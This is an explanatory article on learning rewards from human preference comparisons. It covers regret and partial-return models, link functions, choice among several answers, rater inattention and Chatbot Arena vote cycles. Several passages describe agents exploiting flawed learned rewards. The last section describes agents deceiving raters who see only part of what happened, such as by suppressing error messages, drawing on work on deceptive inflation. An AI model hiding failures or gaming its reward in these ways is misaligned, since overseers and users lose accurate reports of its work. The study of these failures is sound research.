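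Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because some people marked pairs as equally good and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie. In a separate test of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return therefore leaves out something that people take into account.

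Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from the choices and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced a near-optimal policy, though the regret model usually gave a slightly higher return. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. The comparison gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return led to policies worse than random moves.

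This result comes from one small game without chance, and the experimenters had taught the participants the reward. Raters of a real system must rely on their own sense of what is good. Still, later researchers have taken up the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters with the change in expected return because partial return matches human judgement poorly. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models.

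### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why RLHF has worked so well with partial return, even if people judge by regret. The two models have the same form, since each adds up one number per step. A developer who fits the partial-return model to regret-based choices therefore learns the advantage of each step and mistakes it for the reward. On the grid, the learned reward is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away, instead of −1 for both.

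With perfect estimates, this mistake does not change the best policies. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by always taking a best action. This holds for any discount factor used in training. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with the value of each state as its potential. The agent can see immediately whether a move was good, and in simulations agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward. They did better still without reinforcement learning, by choosing the action with the highest learned advantage.

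Estimates from limited data can make an agent behave badly, because comparisons of equal-length clips do not fix the overall level of the learned numbers. Suppose the fit adds 1.1 to every step on the grid. A move towards the goal now earns 1.1 and a move away earns −0.9. An agent gains 0.2 each time it steps back and forth, so without a discount it will keep doing this for ever instead of finishing. An error in the other direction can make an agent end a task it should continue. An agent that always picks the action with the highest number is unaffected, because the constant does not change which action that is.

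When the task ends partway through a clip, the 2024 paper suggests filling the rest of the clip with steps that stay in the end state and earn 0 reward. This is a partial remedy. In simulations on 30 small grids, it greatly improved the policies trained on the learned advantage. It brought the highest advantage in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, so some bias towards or against finishing remained. Developers can check for this bias by watching whether the agent stalls before the end or quits too soon.

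### When raters reward anticipation

The mistake is much more dangerous if raters give a behaviour credit for ending in a promising position but ignore how promising its starting position was. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that people judge by the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the rater's estimate of what will follow. Unlike the change in expected return, this score does not subtract the value of the starting state.

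Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show what can go wrong with an example of three states. An agent waits, goes through an unpleasant preparation, reaches a goal and returns to waiting. It can stay in preparation as long as it likes, but when it tries to leave the waiting state, it succeeds only one time in 15. With a reward of 20 for the goal, the numbers are:

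| State | True reward | Expected future value, compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The best policy keeps going round the cycle and earns an average true reward of 1.1 per step. Suppose raters compare pairs of single steps from the same state, and a developer fits a reward that depends only on the state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the last column plus a constant. An agent trained on it stays in preparation forever, because the learned reward there is 16.8 on every step, compared with an average of 2.1 around the cycle. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

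Training on the advantage would have avoided this. Staying in preparation brings the agent no closer to the goal, so it has an advantage of −2.1. The outcome depends on whether the learned reward measures the value of a state or the gain in value from a step. Comparisons from a single starting state can't separate the two, because the value of that state cancels out. The delivery study also doesn't settle how people judge, because its correlation test combined the values of the start and end states into one number.

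The danger is greatest when the agent can easily return to a promising state but seldom reach the real goal. A developer can check whether the agent repeatedly prepares to complete the task without ever completing it.

### What this means for language models

The partial return and regret models predict the same preferences when a chat assistant gives a single answer, because the two answers being compared start from the same prompt and end the task. The models differ in longer conversations. Developers have usually trained the assistant to maximise the score of each reply on its own, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the scores are rewards, this training ignores everything that happens later in the conversation.

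Knox and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that the procedure makes more sense if raters judge by regret. The score is then an advantage, which includes the effects on later turns, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may lead to a much better answer. A rater who judges by regret can prefer it to a hasty guess, and the assistant will learn to ask.

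This interpretation explains why a questionable assumption may be harmless, but it is not evidence that raters of chat assistants think ahead, and the delivery study involved only short clips of a van. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) bases a training method on the view that human feedback is about what the model could have done instead. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) had already used regret to train policies directly, without a reward model. Better results from such methods would be only indirect evidence about how people judge, since a method can work well for other reasons.

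### Raters who don't know the best play

The regret model's main weakness is that it requires raters to recognise good decisions. Many people can do this for a van on a grid, but few can for a chess position or a large change to a program. People often want AI systems for tasks they cannot do well themselves.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the problem with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. A rater wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, next to the treasure. The rater therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learning system that knows the real layout and assumes that preferences reflect regret will infer that the rater values something on the left.

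Their alternative is to fit two functions, one for the reward and one for the rater's estimate of what follows. The second function then captures the mistaken belief, so it doesn't distort the reward. They assume that a reward exists and that a person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. Under these assumptions, they prove that any pair of functions that fits the person's preferences over all finite segments contains a correct reward. The method also works if people judge by partial return, since the second function can then be 0 everywhere. However, the method requires learning a second function, and comparisons must cover different starting states to separate it fully from the reward.

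Raters may also know the best behaviour but misjudge how well the agent can carry it out. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the best policy in the regret formula with the policy the rater expects the trained agent to follow. They prove that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the resulting policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 10. The result assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and a policy consistent with all of them.

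A test of the idea used simulated raters and an agent that sometimes moved at random near a cliff. When half the agent's moves were random, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed perfect play. When only a tenth were random, raters with the accurate belief produced a lower return, 1.5 compared with 3.1. Accurate beliefs therefore helped when the agent moved at random often enough.

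Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared fast driving with cautious driving. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favoured caution more (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed clearly from a third that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. But a developer can easily apply the result by showing raters typical behaviour from the current agent before they choose. Showing only the agent's successes would bias the data.

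*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) models people as judging each behaviour by its partial return plus a rough estimate of how well the policy they are watching will do next. This is less demanding for raters, who only have to imagine the agent carrying on as before.

| Account | Score of a segment | What the rater has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards in the segment | Only what happened |
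| Regret | Value lost through worse actions, with the sign reversed | The best possible play |
| Change in expected return | Partial return plus the gain in the state's best value | The best possible play, and luck |
| Bootstrapped return | Partial return plus the rater's estimate of what follows | The future, rightly or wrongly |
| Assmus and colleagues | Partial return plus the expected future of the watched policy | How this agent will carry on |
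| Dandekar and colleagues | Advantages under the policy the rater expects | How the trained agent will act |

### Training raters to fit a model

Developers can also try to get people's preferences to follow a chosen formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game. They told some raters the partial return or regret of each segment, trained others to work it out, and changed only the question for others. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

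| Method | People per group | Effect on fit to partial return | Effect on fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each segment's score | 39–43 | Better | Better |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Better | Better |
| Training in one game, choosing in another | 10 | Better | No clear change |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly better | Too small to distinguish from chance |

Showing raters the score requires knowing the true reward, so it is useful only as a proof of concept. Training raters in a practice game is more realistic, because the experimenters can invent that game's reward. But the preferences of raters trained to use regret did not fit it any better in a new game about a spaceship. These raters also reported more trouble concentrating, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations tired them. Untrained raters in the new game followed regret more closely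 than trained raters followed partial return. Asking people to judge the decisions intuitively may work better than teaching them arithmetic.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to use the change in expected return. The only statistically significant shift was towards regret. Each group had only about ten people, and the tests counted individual choices rather than people, so the results are less certain than the significance levels suggest. A developer should pilot a new question before relying on it.

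A closer fit between people's choices and the preference model doesn't always produce a better reward. In most of the experiments, rewards learned from the influenced choices led to near-optimal policies more often. The exception was training people to use partial return in the same game. These people followed the model more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed poorly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the model's identifiability problems.

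Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions. A rater can judge that winning a lottery is better than losing and also that buying the ticket was a mistake. Each dataset needs its own formula, so developers should record which question every rater answered. They should also keep some choices from untrained raters, because good predictions of trained raters' choices may show only that the training worked.

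## Modelling the noise in people's choices

Partial return, regret and the other accounts of what raters judge each give a segment a score. A developer also needs a link function, a rule that converts the difference between two segments' scores into how often raters choose one over the other. Liu and colleagues describe the standard assumption that this rate depends only on the difference in rewards. The Bradley–Terry model adds the assumption that the link function is the logistic, an S-shaped curve. Developers need such a curve to infer from comparisons how much better one option is, and a different curve can lead to a different decision from the same choices.

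### A gamble that depends on the curve

Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 99.9% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. A developer can choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 6.5% and C otherwise. The main alternative to the logistic curve is the cumulative normal curve.

| | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 6.91 | 3.09 |
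| Gap between B and C | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Value of B, with C at 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Value of the gamble, with C at 0 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Better option | Gamble | B |

Both curves reproduce both choice rates exactly. Their units differ, so only the ratio of the gaps can be compared. A's lead over B is 17 times B's lead over C under the logistic curve and 12 times under the normal one. The gamble becomes worthwhile when the chance of A passes 5.5% under the logistic curve and 7.6% under the normal one. A developer who faces a decision like this can fit both curves and see whether the answer changes.

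The curves correspond to different assumptions about raters' errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* assumes that each rater adds a personal bias to the true reward of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. This gives the Bradley–Terry model if the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, and the model Thurstone proposed in 1927 if they follow a normal distribution. Large errors are more common under the logistic distribution, so a preference rate of 99.9% implies a larger gap in reward. Designers of game ratings preferred the logistic curve because it fit better and was convenient, but a good fit to chess results is little evidence that the curve describes how people compare essays.

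Reward gaps are also hard to estimate when nearly all raters choose the same answer. If 999 of 1,000 raters choose A over B, the logistic model gives a gap of 6.91. If one more rater had chosen B, the estimate would be 6.21, and if none had, it would be infinite. For this reason, the same paper recommends comparing answers whose rewards are fairly close.

The opposite advice holds for a developer who needs only the order, because raters make fewer mistakes when answers differ a lot. If the gaps between random pairs follow a normal distribution, Bradley–Terry raters choose the better answer about 67% of the time when the standard deviation is 1 and about 84% of the time when it is 3.

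### Testing the curve

Comparisons among three answers, A, B and C, can test any link function, as they did for Bradley–Terry in the first example, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. But this test barely separates the normal and logistic curves. If A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time, the normal curve predicts that A beats C 89.1% of the time, and the logistic curve predicts 88.1%. Telling these apart would take thousands of votes on each pair.

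A longer series of answers makes the two curves easier to tell apart. If there are six answers and each beats the next 73.1% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that the bottom answer beats the top one about seven times in 1,000, and the normal curve predicts about one time in 1,000. In the gamble example, even a direct comparison of A with C would help little, since C should win 67 times in 100,000 under one curve and 41 under the other.

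Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that rich enough comparisons make it unnecessary to assume a particular curve. Suppose two curves both fit every choice rate. Each gap under the second curve is then some increasing function m of the gap under the first. Gaps add up under both curves, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

Only straight lines through zero satisfy this across a whole range of gaps, so the two curves give the same rewards, up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

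The theorem requires that, for every possible gap u and every small gap v, some prompt has three answers with those gaps, and that raters compare all three pairs. It also requires the same curve to govern every choice, which fails if raters are more consistent about arithmetic than about poetry, or if their attention varies between comparisons. Where choices alone don't determine the size of a gap, other evidence, such as how long raters take to decide, may help.

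*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed noise shape in a different way. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for each of several ordered ratings, and the predicted chance that people prefer A to B is the chance that A gets the higher rating. Bradley–Terry corresponds to a continuous version in which every answer's quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and only the curve's position differs between answers. The new model's distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent an answer that some raters score high and others score low.

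This flexibility does not settle the gamble, however, because only the order of the ratings enters the formula. Changing the top rating from 5 to 50 would change an answer's average rating but none of the predicted choices. Some of the training data are labelled good, normal or bad, but those labels do not specify how much better good is than normal.

### When a ranking is enough

Some uses, such as best-of-N sampling, need only the ranking of answers, not the sizes of the gaps between their rewards. For these, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes a simpler reward model, a classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. Answers that were compared with weak ones will score too high, so the method suits data in which the developer paired answers at random.

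The paper also proves that a model that agrees with noisy raters will mostly agree with the true order, but the guarantee is weak at realistic noise levels. The theorem guarantees the right order for 75% of pairs only if the model matches at least 99.6% of the raters' choices, and human raters disagree with one another far more than 0.4% of the time.

When comparisons are sparse, even the ranking can depend on the curve. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, C beats D 90% of the time and D beats B 90% of the time, and there are no other comparisons. The logistic curve puts A 4.6 above B and C only 4.4 above B, so A ranks first. The normal curve puts A 2.3 above B and C 2.6 above B, so C ranks first. Comparing A with C directly would easily settle which ranks higher.

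The training method in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) avoids the link function by using only the direction of a preference. It works when the link function is unknown because it does not estimate the size of the reward.

A drift penalty rules out this shortcut, because the best policy then depends on the sizes of the gaps. Kallus sets a limit on how far the policy may drift, instead of a weight for the penalty, so the scale of the rewards need not be known. One version of the method searches for the policy whose implied rewards best explain the choices under any increasing curve. Kallus tested the approach on synthetic data and on the language model Qwen3 and presents the results as a proof of concept.

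### Choosing among more than two answers

Some developers ask raters to pick the best of several answers. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry gives each answer a probability of being chosen that is proportional to exp(r). Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHF and IIA* that this formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two answers stays the same whatever other answers are on offer.

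Their example is a model that guesses a person's favourite pet, in a population split evenly between dogs and cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices. If "feline" is added, the formula predicts a third for each. Real cat lovers would split their half between the two synonyms, and "dog" would still get half.

Xu and colleagues tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether it was choosing between one answer from each model or among one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

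A reward model trained on the pairs almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The one trained on sets of four tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher, and it did worse than random guessing on test pairs.

The arithmetic explains the reversal. Three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, which is about 23% each, so the lone GPT-3.5 answer looks like the favourite with 30%. The fit puts it 0.25 ahead. Under independence, an answer that gets 30% against one rival should get only 12.5% against three such rivals, and the fit attributes the surplus to quality. (A similar illustration in the paper starts from a share of 2/5 and should arrive at 2/11, where the text has 2/3.)

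The simulated raters fell into two camps by design, and the published results cover one question. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how often it does damage in practice.

The error can arise because a model is already good. Suppose 80% of its answers are of the type that most people prefer, and each query contains four of its answers. A theorem by Xu and colleagues implies that, with enough data, training will make the model give only the less popular type if fewer than 66% of people prefer the popular one. This happens because the votes for the popular type are split among several answers.

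Xu and colleagues suggest converting such choices into pairs, but warn that this may also have flaws. The simplest conversion, in which the winner beats each of the other three answers, leads to the same mistake. In 100 queries, GPT-4's 70 wins yield one victory each over GPT-3.5, while GPT-3.5's 30 wins yield three each over GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 leads by 90 victories to 70. If raters ranked all four answers and the developer split the rankings into pairs, GPT-4 would win 70% of the pairs with one answer from each model, as it should.

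Even when trained on pairwise comparisons, some methods favour ideas that can be worded in many ways. In inclusive learning, the model's probability for an answer is also used as the answer's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 equally good wordings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. Training makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Long answers have more equivalent wordings than short ones, so this kind of training favours long answers.

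### Separating what people want from how they err

Every curve so far assumes that people are more likely to choose the better option. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what can be inferred from behaviour without that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

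Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Suppose someone on the nine-cell grid always takes a shortest route to the goal. They may want to reach it and plan well, want to avoid it but always choose the worst way to do so, or want nothing and move out of habit.

Observing people in more environments may not help, although it resolved some of the ambiguities in demonstrations by noisily rational experts. An agent that doesn't know the reward also risks a large loss, because whatever it does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

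The same problem exists for comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry formula, where b measures the raters' consistency, reversing the signs of both b and every reward leaves each choice rate unchanged. The choice data therefore can't distinguish a rater who prefers A and usually picks it from one who prefers B but usually picks A by mistake.

Scientists often choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and prove two results for any reasonable programming language:

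1. The habit explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can also generate it. A few extra lines can take that behaviour and build a planner that ignores rewards and always acts this way.
2. Every explanation has a reversed twin of about the same length. Writing "minimise" for "maximise" in the planner and changing the signs in the reward need not make the program any longer.

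They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much longer than the shortest one, because it would have to specify human biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. This is good evidence that the sensible explanation is complicated. It is weak evidence that a shorter one exists, because the habit explanation has to include all of human behaviour, which is complicated as well. The second result does not rely on the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were among the shortest, its reversed version would be about as short.

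### Whether modest assumptions are enough

One reply is that we can begin with some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough to learn the rest from data. For comparisons, assuming only that people choose the better option more often than the worse one rules out the reversed twin. If we also assume that a single unknown curve governs all errors, Kallus's theorem shows that rich enough data determine the rewards up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

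The second assumption is much stronger than it looks, because it rules out any bias that raters share. Suppose the reward fitted to raters' choices is 1 higher for a confident answer than for a hesitant one with the same content. Raters may value confidence at 1, or they may value it at 0 and overrate confident answers by 1. Their choices determine only the sum of the true reward and the shared bias. Assuming that raters are right about most pairs does not help, because it does not specify which pairs they get wrong.

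Both explanations predict the raters' next choices equally well. But when a developer trains a system to do better than the raters' own judgement, someone has to decide whether confidence is part of the task objective or a source of error. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions.

People constantly make these judgements about one another and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions, though not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

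The reply therefore works for random errors but not for biases that all raters share, because more comparisons of the same kind cannot reveal those biases. To model random errors, a developer needs to assume little more than that people choose an option more often as its reward advantage over the alternative grows.

### How wrong a model of behaviour can be

No simple model describes people exactly, so a developer needs to know how much modelling error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate have studied this for rewards inferred from demonstrations. Skalse's 2025 thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brings this work together and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

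For example, suppose a developer fits the noisily rational model to someone who does not follow it. The model matches the frequency of each action to its advantage, so the action the person takes most often in each state gets the highest learned advantage there. Training on the learned reward in the same environment therefore gives an optimal policy as long as the person's most frequent action in every state is optimal. This holds however often they err, and whether or not they avoid serious errors more than minor ones.

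Other uses of the inferred reward function need a more accurate model of noise. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the wrong one 10% of the time, whether the mistake wastes a minute or kills someone. The model would infer the same difference in reward for both mistakes, 2.2, which is the natural logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds of choosing correctly. An agent that had to accept one mistake to avoid the other, perhaps in a new environment, would have no reason to prefer the less serious one.

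A wrong value for the model's parameter b changes only the scale of the reward, but a wrong discount factor can reverse a decision. In the earlier example with Start, Middle and End, an impatient expert with a discount factor of 0.5 took the direct route 20 times as often as the route through Middle.

Now suppose the task calls for a discount factor of 0.9, and the developer wrongly assumes that the expert uses it too. If the developer already knows that the route through Middle earns 0 and then 10, they will infer from the expert's choices that the direct step is worth 12, mistaking the expert's impatience for a liking for the direct route. An agent trained on these numbers goes straight to End, because it values the direct route at 12 and the route through Middle at 9. The direct route is actually worth 8, so the route through Middle is better.

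## Finding out what the raters missed

Under any of the link functions in the previous section, an even split between two answers means that they are about equally good. But raters can also split evenly because one answer has a serious flaw that few of them notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a model that allows for both:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (R_A − R_B)

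R is the deliberative reward, the score a rater would give after taking in everything relevant. Attention is zero or more and can differ from pair to pair. The default covers tendencies unrelated to the reward, such as picking the answer shown first. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which attention is always 1 and the default is always 0.

Suppose one answer to a history question is 0.1 better than another, and attention is 1. Suppose also that two computer programs differ by 5 because one has a security hole, but the hole is so hard to spot that attention is only 0.02. In both cases the log-odds are 0.1, and raters choose the better option 52.5% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 0.1 for both, so training a system on the result only weakly discourages the security hole.

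The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people put effort into getting information and stop when more of it isn't worth the effort. Attention is then 1 divided by the effort each unit of information takes. The theory gives this formula only for one fixed set of facts about the two answers, but Xing assumes that it also describes votes in general.

Sensitivity can vary widely between people, as an experiment on perception shows. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in each trial. According to Xing's analysis, one extra step in the gap raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of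 choosing it, which resembles a default, although people may also look longer at a bar they already favour. Judging angles differs greatly from judging essays, so we can't apply these figures to RLHF.

### Adding up log-odds around a loop

When attention varies, a single reward may not fit the votes. Xing gives an exact test for whether one does. If the comparisons connect all the answers, one reward fits the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

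As with circular preferences, log-odds that come from rewards must sum to zero around any loop, because the differences between rewards cancel. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, we can set one answer's reward to 0 and find any other answer's reward by adding up log-odds along a path between them, because every path gives the same total. The loops still sum to zero when raters give equal attention to all pairs, since this only changes the scale of the rewards, but they usually don't when attention is unequal.

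Xing's example has three answers with deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. Attention and log-odds are in small units, and raters compare all three pairs equally often.

| Comparison | Reward gap | Attention | Log-odds | Gap in the Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 |
| A over C | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 8/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10/3 |

The reward differences from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5 rather than 0, so no reward function fits them exactly. The best fit gives A a reward of 8/3, B 10/3 and C 0. It ranks B above A, even though the majority chose the better answer in every pair.

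Suppose one unit is 0.4. Raters then choose A over B 59.9% of the time, A over C 59.9% of the time and B over C 88.1% of the time. When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their overall share of wins. A wins 59.9% of its comparisons. B usually loses to A, but it beats C often enough to win 64.1% of its comparisons overall, and the fit ranks it first.

Changing how often raters compare each pair might correct the ranking, but collecting more votes in the same proportions would not. When log-odds are small, A regains first place if raters compare it with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. Two companies could therefore learn opposite rankings from the same raters and the same three answers if they chose pairs in different proportions.

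Passing the test does not show that the learned reward is right. If all raters overrate confident answers by the same amount, that error cancels around every loop, just as rewards do. A single reward can then fit the preferences perfectly and still include the error.

### Why more votes may not help

Xing also proves that votes alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. If raters choose A over B 62% of the time, the log-odds are 0.5, and all of these explanations fit:

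| Explanation | Reward gap, A minus B | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and raters see it | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better but raters mostly miss it | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good and raters have a habit of picking A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B is better but the habit of picking A outweighs this | −2 | 0.25 | 1 |

With suitable defaults, any rewards can reproduce any set of choice rates. If we assume there are no defaults, a majority for A shows that A is better, but not by how much. A larger reward model or a different fitting method would not remove this ambiguity.

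Some defaults are easy to measure. If raters favour whichever answer comes first, showing each pair in both orders reverses the default but not the reward gap, so averaging the log-odds of choosing the same answer in each order removes the default. This does not work if raters favour long or confident answers, because an answer's length and confidence stay the same in either order.

Even when attention is known and there are no defaults, low attention makes votes much less informative. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers is better, the true gap is 1, and the chance of a mistake must be at most 5%. Xing's formula gives the minimum number of votes:

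| Attention | Votes needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | about 320 |
| 0.01 | about 32,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

When attention is low, the minimum number of votes is proportional to 1 / (attention² × gap²), so a tenfold drop in attention requires a hundred times as many votes.

This complicates the earlier advice to compare answers whose rewards are fairly close. If raters split evenly because they can't see the difference between two answers, their votes are random. Giving fewer raters more time, or a tool that points out possible flaws, would be better. Collecting response times may help to identify pairs that raters can't tell apart.

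### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two unnamed language models a question and vote for the better answer. Xing started with 57,477 of these contests between 64 models, removed the 31% that ended in ties and kept only pairs of models that still had at least 100 votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing then split the log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a remainder made up of cycles. The cyclic share is the remainder's share of the total vote-weighted sum of squares. It is 31% in the example with A, B and C. Random variation also produces cycles, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was 4.2% in the real data (p = 0.008).

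One score per model summarises these votes well. Using the best score for each model instead of the actual choice rates loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise, whereas the outcome of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. The scores could still include a bonus for style, which the test can't detect.

It is also unclear whether limited attention caused the loops. Xing points out that the votes pool many people and prompts, which could produce the same pattern. The votes also compared whole language models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. The cyclic share was highest for coding questions, at 8.1% compared with 4.5% expected from noise, but there was too little data to be confident (p = 0.088). Xing sees this as consistent with the theory because code is hard to judge. Mathematical answers can also be hard to judge, but they showed no excess of loops.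 Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the main result to p = 0.06.

Another problem is that the simulations treat all votes as independent. In *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, Luo and Liu (2026) simulated items of equal quality and applied a Bradley–Terry test that should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. When votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, it did so 59% of the time. Votes in Xing's data could be correlated if, for example, some people voted repeatedly. With about 200 votes per pair, a correlation of just 0.005 would double the variance of the choice rates and raise the cyclic share expected from noise to nearly 5%, more than Xing observed.

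Luo and Liu's own test addresses the more basic question of whether the votes support any ranking. Fitting produces a ranking even from random votes, as long as comparisons connect all the items. Their test keeps the size of each majority, randomly flips which item it favors, and checks how often a single set of scores explains as much of the variation as it does in the real data. For eight LLaMA models in Chatbot Arena, scores explained 80% of the variation, compared with 26% expected by chance. For the GPT and Pythia models, a Bradley–Terry test found differences but the new test did not, which leaves open whether those votes support a ranking.

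For data that contain loops, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) offers a model with separate ranking and cyclic parts. Such a model describes the votes better, but it can't show whether the loops come from inattention.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes raters can't see the relevant facts, however closely they pay attention. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The same problem arises when coding assistants do much of their work out of the user's sight.

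*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that raters form a belief about what happened from what they can see, then judge by the return they expect under that belief. A developer who assumes that raters see everything will learn this apparent return and train the agent to maximise it. The apparent return would be right on average if raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but real raters don't.

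Lang and colleagues compare a policy that looks best but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. They define two ways in which the policy that looks best can fail:

- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate its return by more on average, and it looks better as a result.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate its return by less on average, but its true return is lower.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the same events always look the same to raters, and the policy that looks best to them is not the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. A policy's apparent return is its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than the best policy, so it must have a larger average overestimate (deceptive inflation) or a smaller average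 underestimate (overjustification).

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers gives a reward of 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes hidden failures. Raters see only a log of the output, and a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

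| After installing the drivers | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, rater 50% suspicious | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, rater 90% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
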